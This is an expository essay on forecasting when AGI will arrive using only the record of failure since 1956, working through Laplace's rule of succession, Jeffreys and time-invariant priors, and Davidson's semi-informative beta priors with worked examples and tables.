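# Forecasting AGI from reference classes and the failure to build it so far

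## The question and the evidence it allows

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means computer programs that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. AI researchers have been trying to build it since the 1950s and have not succeeded. Most forecasts of its arrival extrapolate from what the best systems can do, how quickly they improve and how much computation a human-level system might need. Another method uses none of this evidence. Forecasters instead judge from comparable projects how hard AGI would have looked at the outset, then lower their estimate of the chance of success as years and effort go by without it.

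The fullest treatment of this method is Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. It introduces the problem with a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation in 1956, just as AI research begins. Once a year they learn how much effort has gone into AI, in researchers and computation, and whether anyone has built AGI. They get no other news of the field, such as reports of chess programs, translation software or chatbots. By the start of 2021, they have been told 64 times in a row that nobody has built AGI. What probability should they then give to AGI arriving by 2050, say, or by 2100?

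The recluse still has a little evidence. People in 1956 already knew something about how ambitious scientific projects tend to go, and the 64 failures are also evidence, though it isn't obvious how strong.

### What would count as AGI

Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. A single agent that did everything would qualify, and so would a collection of narrower programs that together covered the same tasks. Software that matched a good lawyer at a hundred times the lawyer's fee would not. "Any human" means that the standard for each task is the best person at it rather than the average one.

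A yes-or-no definition of AGI leaves out partial progress. The recluse would hear the same news in a year when programs came to handle nine tenths of office work as in 1957. Davidson concedes that his judgments about difficulty are also too rough to reflect a small change in the definition, so a slightly easier version of AGI would probably get the same forecast. Large changes in the definition do require different starting estimates, as with a chess grandmaster program and a superintelligence.

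### Why the count starts in 1956

In the summer of 1956, a small group of scientists met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* describes the meeting as the birth of the field. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, written in August 1955 and later reprinted in *AI Magazine*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (2006) conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They proposed a two-month study by ten men, and thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, including the use of language, the forming of abstractions and self-improvement.

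The workshop itself was much more modest. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, John McCarthy (1987) recalled that the Rockefeller Foundation gave half of the $15,000 he and his co-organisers had requested, that almost all the guests came for short stays that did not all overlap, and that they did no real joint work. Some work on AI also predated the workshop. Alan Turing had proposed using stored-program computers for AI in 1950, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had, as far as McCarthy could tell, worked on it continuously since 1954. McCarthy thought the workshop's contribution was to name the subject and draw engineers' attention to it.

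The open declaration of a goal is arguably what matters for counting failures. We learn almost nothing about how hard AGI is from its absence in 1900, because nobody was seriously trying to build it. Davidson wants a start date before which failure says very little about the chances afterwards, and 1956 fits. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explainer of the method, also justifies 1956 as plausibly the first year of serious trying. The count starts at the end of that year, so 1957 is the first year counted and 2020 is the 64th.

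One can argue for other start dates. Davidson considers 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, and 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. He suggests that anyone who thinks the field had no chance of producing AGI in its first ten years can start in 1966. He also notes that an observer in 1956 might have taken AI for a passing fad within computer science, so treating it as a serious discipline from the beginning relies on a little hindsight.

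### What the recluse may and may not use

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes an inside view of a project from an outside view. Davidson's shorter summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, applies the distinction to AGI. A forecaster taking the inside view maps out the steps that lead to AGI and estimates how long each will take. The outside view relies on a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their success rate to inform the forecast.

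Choosing the reference class takes judgment, because any project belongs to many classes. AGI is an ambitious technology that researchers in an established science are openly trying to build, and such efforts have often succeeded within decades. It is also a technology that would transform work and society, and very few of those have appeared. A forecaster who compares AGI to antibiotics and the moon landing will expect it sooner than one who compares it to the Industrial Revolution.

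Davidson lets the forecaster draw on:

- the years since 1956, the number of AI researchers in each of them and the computation that went into AI systems, together with projections of all these;
- the bare fact that nobody has built AGI;
- reference classes and general background, such as the record of science and engineering over the last few centuries and the huge impact AGI would probably have;
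- the view of most relevant experts that AGI is feasible in principle;
- some common sense about the shape of a forecast. Success in the 501st year of trying, after 500 failures, should look less likely than success in the 51st year after 50.

He shuts out:

- what AI systems can do and how they work, including any comparison with people or with the brain;
- rates of progress, and estimates of what fraction of the way to AGI the field has come;
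- the beliefs of AI researchers about when AGI will arrive;
- estimates of how much computation AGI would take;
- arguments from physical limits or from theorems in computer science.

The exclusion is strict enough to rule out even the mild remark that the best systems of 2021 were still some way short of AGI, so AGI would not arrive before 2023.

The restriction on evidence is also less tidy than the thought experiment suggests. Experts may tell the recluse whether AGI is possible but not when to expect it. Guesses at the necessary computation are excluded, yet Davidson later uses two based on the human brain because they would have been natural guesses in 1956. The figures on research effort also give indirect evidence of progress. A recluse who reads that the number of AI researchers is growing unusually fast will suspect that the research is going well, since people seldom rush to join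 a field that is making no progress. Davidson acknowledges that fast growth is evidence of progress and that his formulas for counting research effort leave this evidence out. Presumably this makes the forecast somewhat too low, though it is hard to say by how much.

A forecast that ignores the most interesting evidence is useful partly because that evidence is hard to interpret. An inside view depends on difficult judgments, and the forecaster may be wrong about which steps AGI requires. Davidson offers the outside view as a starting point. Someone who arrives at 5% this way can then ask whether everything the recluse has not heard, taken together, raises that probability, lowers it or has no clear effect.

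The isolation experiment also helps assess a common sceptical argument, that AGI will not be built soon because people have tried for decades and always failed. To judge how much weight that argument deserves, we have to consider the failures separately from our opinions about the latest systems. The experiment does this, and I think that is the better reason to take it seriously.

The method helps little when the evidence it excludes is good. Once Apple has announced the date of the next iPhone, nobody needs a reference class to predict it. A forecaster could predict the number of transistors on a chip by extrapolating a steady trend. A large civilization on Mars would give clear warning signs long in advance, so their absence rules it out for the near future. Davidson reserves the method for cases where the admissible evidence suggests no particular duration or deadline and the forecaster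 is deeply uncertain about the difficulty. He says that the more someone trusts inside-view arguments about AGI, the less they should rely on his numbers. By late 2026, the method excludes a great deal of news about AI.

### Updating on silence

The arithmetic of learning from failure is easiest to see in a small case. A prior is a degree of belief before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the degree of belief afterwards. Davidson imagines a red button whose maker has flipped a coin. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound. If it landed tails, each press has a 1% chance. Nobody has revealed how the coin fell, so the prior for heads is 50%, and the chance of hearing something on the first press is

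0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.405.

Someone presses the button and hears nothing. Silence had a probability of 0.20 under heads and 0.99 under tails. Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior by the probability of what actually happened and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

posterior for heads = (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.100 / 0.595 ≈ 0.168.

Tails now has a probability of about 0.832, so the chance of a sound on the next press is 0.168 × 0.80 + 0.832 × 0.01, or about 14.3%. One silent press has lowered the estimate from 40.5%, although the button has not changed.

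Davidson applies the same reasoning to AGI. If someone gives equal weight to two views, one on which AGI had an 80% chance of arriving by 2020 and one on which it had a 1% chance, then learning that it did not arrive shifts their belief towards the pessimistic view by the amount just calculated.

But the size of the drop depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose that heads had meant a 1% chance of a sound per press and tails a 0.1% chance. The first press would then have a 0.550% chance of making a sound, and after one silence the next press would have a 0.548% chance. The drop is tiny because silence was very likely either way. Similarly, decades of failure to build AGI lower a forecast substantially only if the forecast gave success a real chance in those decades.

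Each press is a trial, a unit of effort that might have succeeded. For AGI, the simplest trial is a calendar year. Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1% rise in the total number of researcher-years, or as a 1% rise in the computation behind the largest AI system. He assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, *p*. In the button example, *p* could take only two values. For AGI, he spreads belief over all the values between 0 and 1, and Laplace's rule of succession is the simplest version of this approach. Epoch AI warns against confusing *p*, which is fixed in the model, with the forecaster's estimate of *p*, which falls with every failure.

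Davidson calls his result a prior, although he notes that it is technically a posterior because it already accounts for the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020. It is a prior with respect to the evidence he excluded.

### Two probabilities for the same year

Before anyone touches the button, how likely is it that the first sound will come on the second press? Two things have to happen, a silence and then a sound, so the answer is 0.595 × 0.143, or about 8.5%. After one silent press, the chance of a sound on that same second press is 14.3%. Both figures are correct. They answer different questions, and the gap between them persists:

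| Press | Chance that the first sound comes here, as seen before any press | Chance of a sound here, given that all earlier presses were silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The unconditional probability of AGI in year *n* is the probability, as seen from 1956, that AGI first arrives in that year. The conditional probability is the probability that AGI arrives in year *n* given that it has not arrived in any earlier year. Davidson offers both as degrees of belief that a reasonable person might hold, not as objective chances.

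The difference would exist even if failure taught us nothing. Suppose someone in 1956 was certain that each year had exactly a 1% chance of producing AGI. They would have given 2026, the 70th year of effort, a probability of 0.99⁶⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.5%, because there was about an even chance that AGI would arrive before then. At the start of 2026, after 69 failures, they would give it 1%. So a low probability for 2026 in a 1956 forecast doesn't justify an equally low one at the start of 2026. If they were instead uncertain about *p*, each failure would also lower the conditional probability, as in the right-hand column of the table.

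If *h*ₙ stands for the conditional probability in year *n*, the two are related by

P(first success in year *n*) = *h*ₙ × (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ₋₁).

A forecast made after *m* failures needs only the conditional probabilities of the years still to come. The chance of success at some point in the next *k* years is one minus the chance that all of them fail:

1 − (1 − *h*ₘ₊₁)(1 − *h*ₘ₊₂) … (1 − *h*ₘ₊ₖ).

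After one silent press of the button, the chance of hearing a sound on at least one of the next two presses is 1 − (1 − 0.143)(1 − 0.041), or about 18%.

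## Laplace's rule and the first estimates, up to 2020

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace (1749–1827) devised his rule of succession while working on a question about the sun. The rule is a way to estimate an unknown chance of success, *p*, from past trials.

### The sunrise problem

Three sunrises in a row are poor grounds for certainty about the fourth, as Davidson points out. Yet someone who knew only that the sun had risen every day so far, and who naively took the share of past days on which it rose as the probability that it will rise tomorrow, would arrive at 100%. For AGI, the same method would have given a probability of zero after the first failed year and after every failed year since.

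Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown probability of success. He started from a uniform prior, which gives equal belief to equal ranges of that probability, so a value between 0 and 0.01 is as likely as one between 0.50 and 0.51.

With AGI, all the trials so far have been failures. If each trial succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As with the button, we multiply the prior by this quantity and rescale. The area under (1 − *p*)ⁿ between 0 and 1 is 1/(*n* + 1), so the rescaled density is (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that the next trial succeeds is the average of *p* under that density:

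∫₀¹ *p* (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession for an unbroken run of failures. If *s* of the *n* trials had succeeded, the probability of success on the next trial would be (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* derives the same result without calculus, using billiard balls rolled at random across a table. The first ball's distance from the left edge represents *p*, and each later ball is a trial that succeeds if it stops to the left of the first. After *n* failures, *n* balls lie to the right of the first. The next ball is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 2 places in the left-to-right order, and only the leftmost is a success, so the probability of success is 1/(*n* + 2).

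Davidson reads the formula as the fraction of trials that succeed, counting one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the first real trial. He calls these virtual observations and traces the idea to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The virtual success keeps the estimate from ever falling to zero.

Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises, and Arbital puts the resulting odds of another at about 1,826,251 to 1. Arbital objects that the rule treats all values of *p* as equally likely beforehand, although even in Laplace's day "the sun always rises" and "the sun never rises" deserved some extra probability. The corresponding hypothesis for AGI is that nobody can ever build it. A uniform prior gives that hypothesis zero probability, so under Laplace's rule AGI is certain to arrive eventually, however many failures come first.

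### Sixty-four failures

By the end of 2020, the recluse had heard of 64 failed years. The rule then gives AGI a probability of 1/66, or about 1.5%, in 2021. The chance of another failure is 65/66. If 2021 fails too, the chance of failure in 2022 rises to 66/67, and so on. Over the 16 years to the end of 2036, most of the terms cancel:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80.

So the rule gives about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. (Davidson's printed product runs one factor further, to 81/82, but this doesn't affect the rounded answer.) More generally, after *n* failures the chance of success within the next *k* trials is

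*k* / (*n* + *k* + 1).

Davidson chose 2036 so that people could compare his result with an earlier estimate by Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy. In a 2016 blog post, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at more than 10%. The two estimates are only loosely comparable, because transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It is defined by its effects rather than by whether it can do every cognitive task. Karnofsky was also giving a personal estimate, so he was free to consider what AI systems could do.

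Laplace's rule would have given a higher probability than Karnofsky's minimum. At the end of 2016, after 60 failures, it put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at 20/81, or about 25%. Four more failures brought this down to 16/81, or about 20%, partly because the estimate of *p* was lower and partly because four fewer years remained.

### Earlier uses of the rule

Others applied this reasoning to AGI before Davidson. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* describes an informal version that uses only the facts that people have tried to build AGI for about 60 years and have not succeeded. For this argument it cites *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, the edited transcript of a talk Buck Shlegeris gave to a student group at Stanford in January 2020.

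The philosopher Toby Ord had promoted the rule as a general tool. An undated note from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) records a seminar in which he described it as a simple way to construct a prior for events that have never happened. According to the note, belief in such an event should decline steadily as time passes without it.

The most developed of these early attempts was *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013), a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New Paper* explains, Fallenstein and Mennen forecast when people would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI required, not when AGI itself would arrive. They compared this to the moment an aeroplane starts taxiing to the runway, some time before take-off.

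This target makes a forecast based only on past failures less likely to be too high in the short run. Looking at current systems may be enough to rule out AGI next year, and such a forecast for AGI itself would then be too high. It is harder to rule out that next year we will see clearly how far away AGI is.

For the time until taxiing, Fallenstein and Mennen proposed a Pareto distribution, the long-tailed curve that economists use for incomes. If *T* years have passed without the event, a Pareto distribution gives the probability of at least *t* more years without it as

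(*T* / (*T* + *t*))^α,

where the number α sets how quickly the tail falls away. Laplace's rule was one of their arguments for this shape, and Davidson notes that their preferred version is what the rule turns into when the trials become infinitely short. That version has α = 1.

The formula depends only on the ratio of *t* to *T*, a property called scale invariance. For any given α, the chance of success before the waiting time doubles is therefore the same however long the wait has been. With α = 1 that chance is 50%, so someone who has waited 20 years gives even odds of success in the next 20, and someone who has waited 30 years gives even odds of success in the next 30. With α = 2 the chance is 75%.

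MIRI concluded from the skewed shape that people should put more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed forecast with the same median would suggest. Counting from 1956, a forecaster in 2013 had seen 57 years of failure. With α = 1, the median wait is another 57 years, but the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/67, or 15%. Under a normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 15 years, that chance would be about 0.1%.

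Davidson also credits Fallenstein and Mennen with an argument against using the normal distribution for this purpose. Its tail falls so fast that, once the expected date has passed, each further year of failure raises the estimated probability of success in the next year. After 500 years of failure, a forecaster should not become more confident each year that success is imminent.

Scale invariance is a problem early in the search. If 30 years of failure imply a certain chance of success in the next 30, then one year of failure implies the same chance in the next year. Davidson finds this unreasonable, because people in 1957 already had grounds for thinking that AGI would take much longer than two years. He accepts scale invariance once the search has gone on much longer than anyone first expected and the failures have become the main reason for doubt.

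### Even odds in the first year

Laplace's rule itself causes the trouble with 1957. Before any trials, *n* is zero and the rule gives 1/2. In the summer of 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research, a 91% chance (10/11) within ten years, and a chance of more than 98% (64/65) by the end of 2020.

No sensible observer would have held those beliefs. Even McCarthy and his colleagues, who were optimists, proposed only a significant advance on some parts of the problem in their first summer. The uniform prior gives AGI even odds of arriving in the first year, as if nothing else were known, and so leaves out the common knowledge that very ambitious research projects seldom succeed at once.

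*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* attributes the problem to the uniform prior, which gives far too little weight to very small values of *p*. Under this prior, *p* is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.0001 as between 0.3456 and 0.3457. But many real processes rarely succeed, and it is hard to think of a reason why one would succeed with a probability in the second range.

The early optimism still affects the forecast in 2020. Under Laplace's rule, the failures so far are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. A better-informed forecaster would also have thought, before the first failure, that any single year of work on so hard a problem was unlikely to succeed. Accounting for this lowers the 20% estimate, and Davidson does so by making the first-trial probability adjustable.

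Other standard ways of representing ignorance do not escape the problem. The Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more belief near 0 and near 1, on the idea that many things almost always happen or almost never do. In terms of virtual observations, it starts with half a success and half a failure. After *n* failures, the probability of success on the next trial is therefore

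0.5 / (*n* + 1).

With no failures this is again 50%. The chance of AGI within the first ten years comes to

1 − (1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × … × 19/20) ≈ 82%,

which is lower than Laplace's 91% but no more believable. The Jeffreys prior does react faster to failure, because real observations soon outweigh such a small stock of virtual ones. After 64 failures it gives 1/130 for the next year and about 11% by 2036.

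That is roughly half of Laplace's figure. Both priors are supposed to express ignorance, start at 50%, and are updated on the same 64 failures, so ignorance alone evidently does not determine the forecast. After one failed year, the Haldane prior, which has no virtual observations, gives AGI no chance of ever arriving, as does the naive method of using the share of past successes.

### The length of a trial

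Another fault of Laplace's rule is that someone has to choose how long a trial lasts. The sunrise problem has a natural unit, since the sun rises once a day, but AI research doesn't. If each trial lasts two years, the first decade contains five trials, and the rule gives AGI a 5/6 chance of arriving in that decade. If each trial lasts a month, the decade contains 120 trials and the chance is 120/121.

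| Length of a trial | Chance of AGI in the first ten years, as seen in 1956 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036, after 64 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 19.5% |
| One year | 91% | 19.8% |
| One month | 99% | 20.0% |

Every row uses the same facts, but the forecasts differ because a forecaster who switches from years to months also changes the prior, usually without noticing. The prior goes from even odds of success in the first year to even odds in the first month, which is far more optimistic.

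The last column is almost constant, however. The unit of time doesn't matter much after 64 years, so anyone interested only in the forecast from 2020 onwards could ignore this fault. The excessive optimism about the first year is harder to dismiss because it doesn't fade at the same rate. Its importance depends on how long AGI should have been expected to take.

### "It has lasted this long"

People often use a version of Laplace's rule without knowing it. They reason that if something has lasted *Y* years, it will probably last about *Y* more. The formula for *k* trials gives this almost exactly. After *n* failures, the chance of success reaches one half when *k* = *n* + 1, so 64 years without AGI imply an even chance of at least another 65. ("About *Y* more" has to mean the median here. The rule's average waiting time is infinite, because very long waits keep too much probability.)

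The inference fails badly for a building that went up a month ago. It gives the building an even chance of falling down within about another month and only about a 1/13 chance, or 8%, of standing for another year. People already know that buildings generally stand for decades, and one month without a collapse adds almost nothing to that knowledge.

Davidson has used the example of a building to argue against Laplace's rule. Issawiki objects that we know a good deal about how long other buildings last, and the rule is meant for people without such knowledge. This is a fair defence of the rule for somebody who is completely ignorant. It does less to support applying the rule to AGI, because the recluse knows about other ambitious research projects, much as we know about other buildings.

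The inference is nearly right when the record is long compared with what anyone would have expected at the start. If a religion has survived for 2,000 years, its age is the best evidence that it will survive for many more centuries. Guesses about its prospects from its first decade hardly matter now.

Laplace's rule may or may not suit AGI, depending on how long a person first expected it to take. Someone who guessed ten years in 1956 had waited more than six times that long by 2020. The failures far outweighed the original guess, so Laplace's rule would work quite well for them. For someone who guessed 300 years, only about a fifth of that time had passed, so the guess should still count for more than the failures. Laplace's rule gives both people a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

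### A rule without trials

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) set out to remove the rule's dependence on trial length. They imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake and want the chance of another quiet decade. Ada treats the decade as a single trial, so Laplace's rule gives her a 2/3 chance after one failure. Byron treats each year as a trial and gets 11/21, or about 52%. Before any observations, Ada's method gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2 and Byron's gave it 1/11.

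Sevilla and Erdil solve this by doing without trials and assuming instead that events arrive at random at an unknown average rate, λ, per unit of time. In this model, called a Poisson process, the probability of no event during *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*). The forecaster then needs a prior for λ that does not depend on whether time is measured in years or months.

Suppose that the forecaster changes units, so that a rate of λ in the old units is λ′ in the new ones, with λ = *c*λ′. A prior density *f*(λ) then becomes *c* *f*(*c*λ′). For the prior to keep its form in every unit, we need

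*c* *f*(*c*λ′) = *f*(λ′) for every positive *c* and λ′.

Only a density proportional to 1/λ satisfies this condition. It gives equal weight to rates between 0.001 and 0.01 a year and rates between 0.1 and 1 a year, since each range spans a factor of ten.

There is a catch. The total area under 1/λ is infinite, so the curve is not a proper probability distribution. Observations can repair it. After *S* events in *T* years, with *S* at least 1, the posterior is proper, and the probability of no event in the next *t* years is

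(1 + *t*/*T*)^(−*S*).

But AGI has not arrived, so *S* = 0, and this formula gives a probability of 1 that it never will. The years of failure have ruled out high rates, but the area near λ = 0 is still infinite, so all the probability goes there.

Sevilla and Erdil therefore go back to Laplace's rule and make its trials shorter and shorter. If *T* years contain *N* trials, then the next *t* years contain *Nt*/*T* of them, and the chance that all of these fail is

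(*N* + 1) / (*N* + *Nt*/*T* + 1).

As *N* grows without limit, this approaches

(1 + *t*/*T*)^(−1) = *T* / (*T* + *t*).

They also derive the same formula from a weak version of Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of prediction that favours simple hypotheses. The formula amounts to adding one virtual success to the prior based on 1/λ. It is also the Pareto distribution with α = 1, so the 2022 rule has the same form as the distribution Fallenstein and Mennen favoured in 2013.

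For AGI at the end of 2020, *T* is 64 and *t* is 16. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2036 is 64/80, so the chance of AGI is 20%. For 2021 alone, the rule gives a chance of 1/65, compared with 1/66 under Laplace's rule with yearly trials. It gives an even chance of AGI within 64 years.

The new rule eliminates the dependence on trial length, but Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that it does not reduce the excessive optimism at the start. The virtual success makes very low rates unlikely from the outset, so they warn that the rule gives poor guidance when the observation period has been short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. They consider it safe to use once there is enough evidence to overwhelm the prior.

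Their earthquake forecasts for Chile show how the gap between two methods' estimates can narrow when there are successes to count. From the dates of the last three earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, they calculated a 62% chance of another by 2030, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gave 76%. From 14 earthquakes going back to 1906, they calculated 56%, while Laplace's rule with yearly trials gave about 61%. For AGI, the only record is the time that has passed without it.

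Near the start date, the time-invariant rule gives more extreme estimates than the version it replaces. One month after AI research began, it would have put the chance of AGI within the following year at 12/13. Sevilla and Erdil recommend that forecasters in this position include what they know about the likely wait in the prior, as semi-informative priors do.

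## The 2021 update rule, with years as trials

Davidson replaces the uniform prior with a more flexible family, the beta distributions, to bring the first-trial probability below one half. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends a lower figure for unprecedented events in general and suggests taking it from reference classes or common sense.

### The beta prior and the four inputs

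A beta distribution spreads belief over the numbers between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, fix its shape, and its density at *p* is proportional to

*p*^(α−1) × (1 − *p*)^(β−1).

Setting α and β both to 1 gives Laplace's uniform prior, and setting both to one half gives the Jeffreys prior. In terms of virtual observations, α is the number of successes and β the number of failures. The average of *p* under the prior is α/(α + β).

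A failed trial has probability 1 − *p*, so Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior density by 1 − *p*. This raises β by one and leaves α unchanged, giving another beta distribution with more weight near zero. Others had already used beta distributions to generalise Laplace's rule, but in a brief search, Davidson found nobody who had also left the start date and the definition of a trial open to choice.

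His update rule therefore has four inputs. The first is the definition of a trial, which here is a calendar year but could be a researcher-year or an amount of computation. The second is the start date, which determines how many trials have failed. Counting from 1956 gives 64 failures by the end of 2020. The third is the first-trial probability, 1/*N*, which is the average of *p* before any trial and represents how hard AGI looked before anyone tried to build it. The fourth is the number of virtual successes, *v*, which equals α and sets how firmly the forecaster holds that starting estimate. Laplace's rule is the special case with yearly trials, a start in 1956, *N* = 2 and *v* = 1.

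Choosing *N* and *v* fixes the number of virtual failures at *v*(*N* − 1). With one virtual success, the prior density is (*N* − 1)(1 − *p*)^(*N*−2). For *N* = 300, Laplace's uniform prior would reach this same density after 298 failures, so a forecaster who starts at 1/300 is as pessimistic in 1956 as one who started with the uniform prior and then saw 298 years of research fail. The new prior gives about a 5% probability that AGI's annual chance is above 1/100, compared with 99% under the uniform prior.

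### From failures to a forecast

After *n* failures, there are still *v* successes, all of them virtual, and *v*(*N* − 1) + *n* failures. The chance of success on the next trial is the share of successes:

*v* / (*vN* + *n*) = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*).

With *N* = 2, this gives Laplace's 1/(*n* + 2) for *v* = 1 and the Jeffreys figure, 0.5/(*n* + 1), for *v* = 0.5.

The denominator is the sum of *N*, which comes from what the forecaster believed at the outset, and *n*/*v*, which comes from the failures. While *n*/*v* is small compared with *N*, the forecast stays close to the starting estimate. Once *n*/*v* is much larger than *N*, the forecast is close to *v*/*n* and the starting estimate hardly matters. By then the distribution over the remaining wait is almost the Pareto distribution that Fallenstein and Mennen used, with their α equal to *v*.

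For a forecast over several years, take *v* = 1. The next trial fails with probability (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*). The chance that *m* trials in a row all fail is

(*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*) × (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1) × … × (*N* + *n* + *m* − 2)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). The chance of at least one success is one minus this:

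*m* / (*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*).

Before any trial, *n* is zero, and the chance reaches one half when *m* = *N* − 1. So a starting estimate of 1/300 means even odds of success within 299 years.

### The central case

Davidson settles on *N* = 300 after comparing AGI with several classes of past project. In 1956, this gives AGI a 1/300 chance of arriving in 1957 and a 64/363 chance, or about 18%, of arriving by the end of 2020. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/364, or 0.27%. For the 16 years to the end of 2036, the formula gives

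16 / (299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379 ≈ 4.2%.

That is about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives for the same period. The median wait is now 363 years, so the probability of AGI doesn't reach 50% until 2383.

Other starting estimates, with the same start date and one virtual success, give the following:

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by the end of 2020, as seen in 1956 | Chance in 2021, after 64 failures | Chance by the end of 2036, after 64 failures |
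|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 57% | 1/114 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 39% | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 18% | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 6.0% | 1/1064 | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 2.1% | 1/3064 | 0.5% |

At the bottom of the table, the forecast is nearly proportional to the starting estimate, so tripling the starting estimate about triples the forecast. At the top, raising the starting estimate 25-fold, from 1/50 to 1/2, less than doubles the forecast. According to the notes in Open Philanthropy's original edition of the report, this is because 64 failures put a ceiling on the forecast. Even when *N* is 1, which makes success on the first trial certain, the formula gives only 16/80, or 20%. Laplace's rule is already almost at this ceiling.

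The method's forecast for 2036 is 4%. Epoch AI's explainer mistakenly gives that figure as the first-trial probability. A first-trial probability of 4% a year would have led to a forecast of about 15%.

The new rule also gives the same forecast whatever the length of a trial, provided that the forecaster starts from a belief about a period of time. Suppose someone in 1956 gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years. With yearly trials, 20/(*N* − 1 + 20) has to equal 0.1, so *N* is 181. With monthly trials, there are 240 in 20 years, so *N* is 2,161. After 64 years of failure, the forecast for 2036 is 16/260 with yearly trials and 192/3,120 with monthly ones, which are both 6.2%. The forecasts match because the monthly forecaster has twelve times as many trials, and each seemed at the start about a twelfth as likely to succeed.

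### Ten days without rain

The same 64 failures cut Laplace's estimate for the next year from 1/2 to 1/66, but cut an estimate of 1/1000 only to 1/1064. Davidson explains the difference with the example of a traveller who arrives in a country knowing little about its climate and sees no rain for ten days.

Here each day is a trial, and there is one virtual success in total. If the traveller first put the chance of rain on a given day at 1/2, the ten dry days lower it to 1/12. If they first put it at 1/50, the same ten days lower it only to 1/60. In both cases the failures add ten to the denominator, which lowers the chance much more when the denominator starts at 2 than when it starts at 50.

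As with the silent button, the size of the drop depends on how surprising the news was. The first traveller had given ten dry days in a row a probability of 1/11, and the second had given them 49/59, or 83%. The median wait for rain grows by ten days for both travellers, from 1 to 11 days for the first and from 49 to 59 for the second.

If the estimate stayed at 1/300 for every year, the chance of AGI over 16 years would be 1 − (299/300)¹⁶, or 5.2%. Updating on more than six decades of failure lowers this by one percentage point, to 4.2%. With a starting estimate of 1/100, updating lowers the forecast from 15% to 8.9%, and with 1/1000, from 1.6% to 1.5%. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely by 2036 must therefore have thought it was a very long way off to begin with, because the record of failure can't be the main reason for their view.

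### How firmly to hold the starting estimate

All these figures assume one virtual success. Davidson shows what other values of *v* would mean for someone who starts at 1/100 and then hears of 50 failed years, followed by another 50:

| Virtual successes | Start | After 50 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/100 | 1/600 | 1/1100 |
| 0.5 | 1/100 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/100 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
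| 2 | 1/100 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/100 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

He counts virtual successes rather than all virtual observations because the total would mix up two judgments. Suppose a forecaster has 20 virtual observations. Ten failures then lower an estimate of 1/2 to 1/3 and an estimate of 1/500 to 1/750. Both fall by a third, although ten failures in a row would not surprise someone who started at 1/500. If the forecaster instead has ten virtual successes, ten failures still lower 1/2 to 1/3, but they lower 1/500 only to 1/501.

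Davidson favours values of *v* between 0.5 and 1, mainly on the basis of intuitions about the table. He finds the drop much too large when *v* is 0.1. If AGI had a 1/100 chance each year, 50 years without it would be unremarkable, so those years shouldn't cut the estimate to a sixth. He finds the drop much too small when *v* is 10. If the annual chance is 1/100, the probability of a hundred failures in a row is only about 37%, so that many failures should lower the estimate below 1/110.

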